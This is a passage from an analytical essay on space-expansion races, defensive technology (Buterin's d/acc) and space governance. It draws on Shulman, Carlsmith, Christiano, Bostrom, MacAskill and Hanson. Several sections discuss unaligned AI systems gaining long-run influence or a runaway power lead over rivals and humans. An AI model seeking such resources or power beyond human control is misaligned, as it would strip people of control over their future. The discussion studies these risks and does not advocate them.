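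In such a race, a small lead can matter much more than in the growth example. Suppose two groups on Earth can each send a ship to every star, at the same speed, and one launches a year before the other. The earlier group reaches every star first and claims them all. If two populations each grew at 2.5 percent a year and one started a year earlier, it would end up with only a little over half of the combined population.

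But launching first does not always win. If the first ships travel at 90 percent of the speed of light and ships launched a year later travel at 99 percent, the later ships overtake them after about 10 light-years. The group that launched first gets only a handful of nearby stars and would have done better to spend another year on its engines.

Technologies that make raiding unprofitable could also intensify the race for unowned resources, because strong defense makes winning that race more valuable. If each claim to a star had a 1 percent chance per year of falling to an attacker, it would last 100 years on average, and nobody would sacrifice much to arrive first. A claim that nobody could ever take away might last as long as the star. An agent that expects permanent ownership therefore has more reason to use up resources to get there sooner.

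### Racing first and enjoying the results later

An expansion race does not have to favor agents that care only about expanding. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman imagined two neighboring civilizations that start spreading through an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could compete almost as well as the Locusts by expanding at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies they could, and only then using the resources they had claimed.

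The Eudaimonians' ships would have to carry instructions to do this, but any ship able to navigate between galaxies and build an industry on arrival would already carry an enormous amount of data. Shulman supposes that the extra instructions might take up a billionth of the ship's storage and slow it by a trillionth. While the Locusts traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, which would matter less than chance differences in the distances between stars.

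The outcome depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart. If the Eudaimonians were 1 percent slower, the Locusts would get behind them and enclose them after about 1,000 light-years. If the penalty were one part in a trillion, enclosing them would take about 10 trillion light-years. The expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light-years out of reach, so the race would end long before the Locusts' advantage mattered.

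Hanson largely accepted this but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a ship is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) stated a more general version for competition with AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much influence. The humans copy the AI's way of gaining resources but use the resources for something else.

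People also don't have to do the work themselves. Carlsmith separates labor from the values that direct it, as when parents hire a guard to protect their children. He thinks biological humans will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers, but that human values could still compete if capable AI systems worked to advance them.

In the growth example, suppose the slower population grows at 2.0 percent only because it spends more on music, holidays and care for the old. If it postpones most of that spending and grows at 2.49 percent, it holds 49 percent of the total in year 400 instead of 12 percent. It can then spend as much on these things as it likes. But 400 years is about 16 human generations, so nearly everyone who postpones the spending will die before it resumes. The plan is easier for a machine, or for people who live much longer than we do.

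Waiting is safe only if nobody else can take the savings. Suppose the patient population holds half of all resources in year 400 but has to spend 60 percent of its share on weapons to keep it, which leaves only 20 percent of the total to enjoy. If easier defense lowers that spending to 2 percent of its share, it can enjoy 49 percent of the total. So defense adds most to the future of patient agents that have kept up in the race, because an agent that has never tried to keep up secures only a small share.

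### When the fastest strategy destroys the prize

The strategy-stealing reply works best when rivals want resources to use later. Carlsmith explains why it could fail against agents with what he calls locust-like values, which aim only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Such an agent might burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wants to live in galaxies cannot copy this strategy and still get what it wants.

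In a hypothetical race for 1,000 galaxies, each of two agents can expand normally or burn 30 percent of every galaxy it claims for extra speed. If only one of them burns, it claims 800 galaxies and the other claims 200. Otherwise they claim 500 each.

| Patient agent | Rival | Galaxies the patient agent claims | What it has left, measured in whole galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expands normally | Expands normally | 500 | 500 |
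| Burns for speed | Expands normally | 800 | 560 |
| Expands normally | Burns for speed | 200 | 200 |
| Burns for speed | Burns for speed | 500 | 350 |

Whatever its rival does, the patient agent ends up with more if it burns. A rival that wants to turn galaxies into paperclips faces the same choice, so both may burn and end up with 350 when they could have had 500. Both would prefer that neither burn, so they have a reason to agree not to, if each can trust the other to keep its word. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such problems because better technology may make promises more reliable.

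A locust-like rival would give up something it wants by not burning resources and gain nothing it cares about, so the patient agent has no agreement to offer it. The patient agent's best response is to burn as well, which leaves it with the equivalent of 350 galaxies. If extra speed required burning more than 60 percent of each galaxy, it would do better to lose the race and keep its 200 galaxies. Defense that takes few resources would still be valuable, because otherwise the locusts might return and take those galaxies too.

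The stakes therefore depend on how much speed an agent can gain by burning resources. If ordinary ships already travel at nearly the speed of light, burning a galaxy might add almost nothing, and the patient agent would get close to half. Shulman adds that the temptation to burn is greatest early in the race. When the universe is nearly full, an agent has few places left to reach, so it can stop burning resources for speed and keep the last galaxies intact.

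Carlsmith admits that choosing locusts as the rival is "a little cheat-sy", because he can search all possible values for one that beats his own, and actual competition might never produce it. But he also thinks competition could gradually make agents more like locusts, since each step toward valuing growth and power for their own sake may give them a small advantage.

Carlsmith is unsure how bad the result would be. Even locusts would need to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and fight one another, and if any mind able to reflect on itself is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. It might also be full of variety. But competition could also remove joy, kindness and everything else that does not help an agent expand. He thinks a very bad outcome is likely enough that people should not allow unlimited competition and hope for the best.

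### What a patient agent cannot postpone

An agent can wait until it has won the race to build concert halls, but it has to keep its promises throughout. If the fastest way to expand involves lying or exploiting others, an agent whose moral rules forbid this must either break them or lose ground. Groups that insist on protecting fragile biological humans have a similar disadvantage. Carlsmith lists both problems among the ways the assumption could fail.

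Buhler compares two groups that value happiness, only one of which also wants to avoid suffering. The group that doesn't care about suffering can expand without checking whether its methods cause pain, for example in the minds that run its ships. The other has to check before it launches, because it cannot undo any suffering it causes. Buhler therefore expects concern about suffering to be at a disadvantage in the race, even if a desire for happiness is not.

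Careful societies may also lose time. If a society takes 50 years to decide whether to settle space at all, a rival that never asks the question can launch 50 years earlier. If the first ship to reach a star keeps it forever, the careful society might lose nearly everything, even if it eventually decides to settle.

The plan also requires future agents to keep the values of those who made it. After traveling for billions of years, a ship must still follow its instructions to stop and build something worth having. Shulman thinks computers can preserve values much better than animals can, because they can compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors. But a ship that learns and redesigns itself must also check that each new design keeps those values, which takes time. An agent that doesn't care what its descendants value can skip this check and expand faster.

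Even perfect strategy-stealing only preserves the agents' starting shares. If patient, peaceful agents hold 5 percent of resources at the start of the race, copying the fastest strategy leaves them with about 5 percent at the end. Conquest or theft before the race could therefore change the agents' shares permanently, and early defense could help by preventing it.

Humans could also lose much of their share at the start by caring too little about the distant future. Christiano recognized that this might give unaligned AI systems a one-time advantage, but did not think it changed the basic reasoning. Suppose humans and an AI each hold half of all resources. The AI invests everything, while the humans invest half and spend the rest. The humans now hold a third of the investments, and if both sides' investments grow equally fast, their share stays at a third forever.

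Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected that even a one-time loss like this could eliminate much of the future's potential value. He also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that a person would not have to choose each step, because she could ask an AI for influence to use later as she wished. But he agreed that people might mishandle the long term, and worried particularly that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

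Dai's objection is more worrying for people alive today. Shulman's ships can wait 10 billion years because someone programmed them to. But before anyone builds such ships, voters, companies and governments have to save resources for a future most of them won't see, and leave control of those resources with agents that share their values. Although defensive technology can protect these savings from theft, it can't stop the owners from spending them.

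### Whether d/acc neglects the race

None of Buterin's four areas of defense would slow a peaceful rival or change who claims unowned stars. Buterin does recognize that a competitor can pull ahead without attacking. He expects machine-run civilizations to do so, and he discussed how leads grow in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours.

The existing ratios of power among AIs stay the same only if they all grow at the same rate. In the interview, he observed that the ratios stay the same if every AI grows exponentially, but two AIs growing at 2.0 and 2.5 percent a year are both growing exponentially, and the faster one eventually has nearly all the power.

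He was more worried about faster-than-exponential growth, in which an AI that is slightly ahead increases its lead even if its rivals grow by the same rule. Suppose each AI's growth rate is always 1 percent a year for every unit of power it has, and one starts with 1.1 units and the other with 1.0. After 80 years they have about 9 and 5 units, and after 90 years they have 110 and 10. With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the first AI's lead would still be 10 percent.

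In Buterin's worst case, an AI makes a sudden jump, perhaps by discovering nanotechnology or a way to multiply its computing power by 100, then expands quickly and finds all the other improvements before anyone else. He doubted that competitors would stay close to one another under such unpredictable conditions.

He made these remarks while discussing whether AI should be centralized, and he was concerned that many rival AIs might not stay evenly matched for long. He was not discussing who would claim unowned resources or whether defense could change that. The remarks show he knows that growth alone can break a balance of power, but they do not solve the problem of expansion.

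This gap may not be serious for Buterin's main aims. In the growth example, the slower population is safe, free and 2,750 times richer after 400 years. That could reasonably satisfy someone who wants people to survive and run their own lives, provided the faster population never becomes strong enough to overwhelm them. The gap is a much bigger problem for the claim that defense could determine which agents dominate the long-run future, because the faster population ends up with 88 percent of resources.

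Other parts of d/acc could help more than defense does. Buterin wants capable tools to be open and widely available, and sharing them can reduce differences in growth. If the slower population learned enough from the faster one to grow at 2.4 percent a year, it would hold about 40 percent of the total in year 400 instead of 12 percent. Buterin also favors joining human minds to computers, which might similarly help humans keep up.

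But sharing works only if the slower population lacks knowledge or equipment. Its members may already know how to grow faster, but grow slowly because they prefer shorter working days or refuse to create minds that suffer.

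## Defense compared with coordination and central limits

A population that chooses to grow slowly can keep its share only if its faster-growing neighbors also limit their growth, and defense cannot make them do so. A world government could order them to, and a treaty could give them a reason to agree. Assadi lists these two, along with defense, as the three conditions for avoiding an evolutionary future. Both could restrict competition more than d/acc can, but they also carry dangers that d/acc tries to avoid. Hanson thinks those dangers are serious enough that people should let the competition continue.

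### Bostrom's case for surveillance

The best-known argument for strong central power is about destruction rather than expansion. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not keep the secret for long, because bright students would work it out, and nobody could confiscate all the glass.

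Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably solve the most serious problems between states. People also have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

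Bostrom still supports differential technology development. He thinks that it can gain time, but that it cannot solve the problem if protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers still have the advantage at technological maturity.

Suppose 10,000 people would each launch one attack to try to destroy civilization. Nobody knows how many successful attacks that would take, but the number is equally likely to have one, two, three or four digits. With no defense, disaster is certain. A defense that stops 99 percent of the attacks still lets 100 through, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. Bostrom uses similar reasoning to estimate that halving the number of would-be attackers might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

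Bostrom's general solution is policing that stops people before they act. In the most extreme version, everybody wears the recording tag that Buterin objects to, and officers respond to anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output. A state could build the system and leave it mostly unused, but it could not safely wait for a threat before building it, because it might have only hours or days of warning. He also wants global governance strong enough to stop states from using such weapons and to make every state police its own territory.

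Bostrom acknowledges that despots could use this surveillance to prevent rebellion and that a world government would be a single point of failure. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

Bostrom's argument is strongest against Nielsen's "recipes for ruin", where d/acc has least to offer. It is much weaker against an expansion race, because the policing it supports is for acts that nearly everyone condemns, which do not include launching a spaceship. A population that ends up with 12 percent of a vastly richer world also would not meet his definition of devastation. A government with these policing powers could stop an expansion race, but it would need a justification other than Bostrom's.

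### Limits on locust-like agents

Carlsmith argues that agents with locust-like values have no reason to accept an agreement to save resources. He therefore concludes that the best futures would probably require restricting competition a good deal, at least with agents of this kind. People might forbid anyone to create them, or limit space settlement, reproduction, economic growth or military power.

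He finds these measures frightening and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. An authority that wants to prevent dangerous rivals has to act while they are still weak, and perhaps before they have done anything wrong. People who favor central control tend to imagine the version they would like best. They might instead get a totalitarian government, or a merely incompetent one that keeps out newcomers as a guild does and stops exploration and learning.

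The authority would also have to keep working for a very long time. Its officials might come to value power for its own sake, which is the change it exists to prevent. And since no pure locusts exist today, it would have to decide how much an agent may value growth.

The risk of tyranny worth accepting from a world authority depends partly on how likely defenders are to have the advantage. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk who gave defenders an 80 percent chance of having the advantage in space estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose roughly 20 percent of the future's expected value. A world authority that prevented that entire loss would be worth having if it had a 10 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that destroyed everything of value, but at 30 percent it would do more harm than good. The commenter would still want precautions for as long as people don't know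 whether space favors attackers or defenders.

### Dividing space before anyone reaches it

A treaty among many powers could limit the race without giving one ruler control. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill gives two reasons to work on rules for space. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that seized resources elsewhere in the solar system could outgrow everyone else without military action. And almost all the resources that anyone will ever use are outside the solar system. He thinks the default rule could well be "seizers keepers".

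Countries could ban large claims in space for now, or require many governments to approve them. The rules could also take effect only when they matter, for example once the space economy reaches 1 percent of Earth's. MacAskill suggests that any new space law include a clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or allowing it only for science. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance today. But officials pay little attention to the subject because they consider rapid expansion into space very unlikely within the next few decades. When they change their minds, they may have only a few years left to negotiate.

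80,000 Hours' *Space governance* is more doubtful about delay, which may need more agreement than countries and companies will ever reach. It recommends deciding in advance how to allocate property and resolve disputes.

Powers have a good reason to settle this early. If two equal rivals each have a 50 percent chance of winning everything, an agreement can guarantee each half and save the resources they would have burned in the race, which were 30 percent of every galaxy in the earlier example. But a power that is already 95 percent sure of winning will probably not accept half. Early agreement also avoids Carlsmith's problem of bargaining with locusts, because none exist yet and the existing powers could promise not to create any.

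Deciding what the shares should be is much harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists allocating these resources as one of the grand challenges that advanced AI would bring. MacAskill admits that he has no good answers about whether everyone should get an equal share, what future generations and digital minds should get, or whether owners may create beings that suffer terribly.

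For that reason he favors agreements that expire unless people renew them. His example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and put those into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

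This works well for a ban on launches but badly for ownership. If an owner can defend a star forever, the other parties cannot take it back when the agreement expires. Countries would have to make the waiting period temporary and settle the allocation before it ended.

### Hanson's case for letting competition continue

Hanson thinks central control is more dangerous than the competition it would restrain. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he describes two ways values could stop changing. A single power could take over and enforce its own values, or competition could gradually make the most successful values universal. MacAskill hopes humanity can put off irreversible decisions, perhaps for centuries, while people work out what a good future would be. Hanson replies that any body strong enough to enforce that delay could also impose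 its values permanently. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a regulator than under competition, and he doubts that careful deliberation has changed values much in the past.

Hanson also questions whether the values that regulators would protect deserve protection. In his view, modern culture changes quickly, with too little selection to remove harmful changes. A world government that tried to preserve today's values would therefore preserve whatever the culture had recently drifted into. Hanson thinks that people who want a value such as open inquiry to survive should make it part of a way of life that can compete. He considers capitalism the strongest force for keeping a culture adaptive, and he expects future societies to still have norms against some of the worst effects of competition.

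In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), Hanson doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to destruction and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

Hanson is right that a regulator's mistakes could last forever. He is less convincing about what competition would produce, and his own model of space colonists is one of the bleaker accounts of the result. Someone at Carlsmith's talk suggested that markets show that competition rewards goodness. Carlsmith answered that markets serve whoever can pay. Two unconscious machines, one pursuing staples and the other paperclips, could trade very successfully in a world with nobody else in it.

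Permanent defense is also a problem for Hanson's view. If the first group to reach a star can hold it forever, selection among owners largely stops once every star has an owner. Anyone who wants selection to continue therefore has some reason to worry about unbeatable defenses as well as powerful regulators. Hanson doubts that any single power could hold out forever, because he expects our civilization to meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years.

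### When the center is the danger

Buterin replies to proposals for central control that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He also blames coercive social distancing and vaccine mandates during Covid for a political backlash that may last decades. A government might misuse Bostrom's cameras, and it might also fund the dangerous research they are supposed to detect.

Suppose any government has a 10 percent chance per century of becoming a tyranny. With one world government, there is a 10 percent chance that everybody lives under a tyrant by the end of the century. With ten independent governments, the chance that at least one becomes a tyranny is 65 percent, but the chance that all ten do is only one in ten billion. Ten governments are better if the free ones can protect themselves from the tyrannies, which is where defense matters most, but worse if a single bad government can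 destroy everyone, which is the case that worries Bostrom.

Buterin accepts some limits. He criticizes a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to race to a decisive lead in AI and then more or less force China to limit its computing power. If limits are necessary, Buterin wants them to apply to everybody equally, as they would under his plan for a hardware pause.

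*Balance of Power* (2026) argues that an organization with twice its rival's resources may make more than twice as much progress and, for example, have 2.02 times the rival's resources a year later. Even if the ratio kept growing by only 1 percent a year, it would be above 5 after a century, and Buterin expects the advantage to increase as the leader pulls ahead. In the past, large organizations were clumsy and their ideas leaked out. Now automation makes them easier to manage, and companies can sell products that customers can use but not inspect or change.

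His remedy is to force knowledge and control to spread. His examples include the European Union's rule requiring a common charging port, China's rules requiring companies to transfer technology, and a possible tax that is higher on more proprietary products. He also likes methods that need nobody's permission, such as independent apps that connect to a social network against its owner's wishes.

Much of this needs a government that can make companies obey. Buterin therefore accepts some authority over what others build and what they keep secret, at least inside a country. Limiting an expansion race between countries, or between groups that have left the Earth, would require the same kind of authority over parties that have their own defenses.

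### Defense also protects rule-breakers

A government can enforce its rules on a company because police can enter the company's offices. If defense is strong enough, nobody can enter without permission. If attackers need 100 times the defender's resources, a group with 1 percent of the world's resources can resist everyone else combined. If attackers need only ten times as much, everyone else combined can overpower any group with less than about 9 percent.

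Because Assadi's countries would be independent, one could refuse to edit digital minds, but nobody could stop its rival from editing them as harshly as it liked.

*The concentration of power in AI labs* cites the writer Alex Chalmers, who argues that decentralization works only within a framework that can coordinate local groups, set boundaries and intervene when something goes wrong. D/acc could supply many of the local groups, but its strongest defenses would make it harder to intervene.

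### A group that builds probes

Suppose a group with 1 percent of the world's resources lives behind defenses that give it a 100-to-1 advantage. It starts building fast probes that can land on an asteroid, copy themselves and move on to other asteroids and eventually other stars. It has attacked no one and promises to take only what nobody owns.

If each probe makes one copy a year, a single probe becomes a billion in 30 years. Suppose everyone else launches one identical probe three years after the group does. From then on, they will have an eighth as many probes as the group, or about 11 percent of the total. If they wait for the group to harm somebody, they could therefore lose most of the solar system. But stopping the group now would mean attacking people who have hurt nobody, and the attack would probably fail.

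None of these writers discusses this exact case, but their arguments suggest different answers.

| Whose argument | What it would permit | What could justify stopping the group |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Launching probes that cannot devastate civilization | Evidence that the probes could also be weapons of mass destruction |
| Carlsmith | Expansion by agents that want more than growth | Locust-like values, if the means of stopping the group are not worse than the probes |
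| MacAskill | Scientific trips, and claims that follow an agreed allocation | Breaking an agreement on space |
| Hanson | Building and launching, with rivals free to compete | Very little, since an authority able to stop the group would be the greater danger |
| Buterin | Building, while others defend themselves and try to catch up | Breaking a limit that applies to everyone equally |

Bostrom's argument would support close inspection, because a machine that can take apart an asteroid might also be able to take apart a city. But inspectors would need the group's permission to enter.

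Carlsmith's test is the hardest to apply. For billions of years, the ships of Shulman's Eudaimonians would look nearly the same as those of his Locusts, so inspectors would have to read the ships' instructions rather than watch what the ships did. A formal proof could show that a probe's software would make it stop at an agreed boundary, but somebody would still have to check that the probe was running that software.

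Buterin's approach would protect what everyone already has, and sharing designs quickly could limit the group's lead. If the others could copy the design and launch two months after the group, rather than three years after, they would have about 47 percent of the probes instead of 11 percent. But the group can refuse to share its design, and its defenses also protect that secret.

MacAskill's approach gives the clearest answer if a treaty already exists. If there is no treaty, or the group never signed it, the other powers can offer the group a share in return for waiting, but a group that expects to win most of the solar system would probably want a very large share.

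### Agreeing first and defending afterward

Agreement and defense work best when the powers first agree on shares, before anyone can launch, and then use defense that takes few resources to protect what each receives. The order matters because, as Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* points out, even later trades and gifts of star systems would depend heavily on who started with what.

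But defense helps whoever is at the star, even if the treaty assigns it to someone else. If a cheat arrives a year before the rightful owner, the cheat gets the defender's 100-to-1 advantage and the owner has to attack. The parties therefore have to catch cheating before or soon after launch.

They could do this without a world government if each power let the others' inspectors live near its launch sites and kept some probes ready. If one power expelled the inspectors and launched, the others could launch a month later and still have almost 49 percent of the probes. A power that preferred its agreed share to a wasteful race would then have little reason to cheat. The threat would not deter a locust, which would enjoy the race, but it would stop it from getting nearly everything. However, a false alarm under this arrangement could start the race it is meant to prevent.

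D/acc is also compatible with a central body that has power only over launches. Each launch could require approval from several independent institutions, as in the plan for a hardware pause, so that no single government could reserve space for itself. This would be a much smaller concession than Bostrom's surveillance, though the body would still need a way to deal with a group that launched without approval.

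Someone who agrees with Hanson could support d/acc without any treaty. Competition would continue, but agents would have to win by growing, trading or inventing instead of raiding. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it must accept that the most expansionist agents may end up with nearly everything.

Giving every group unbeatable defenses and only then trying to ban expansion doesn't work, because the ban would be too hard to enforce. But peaceful agents need protection early, before raiders reduce their numbers, so there is a conflict over timing. Many of d/acc's projects avoid it. Air filters, vaccines and secure hospital computers save lives without keeping inspectors away from a launch site. A missile shield is harder to judge, since the shield that protects a peaceful country's cities today could protect its probe factory later.
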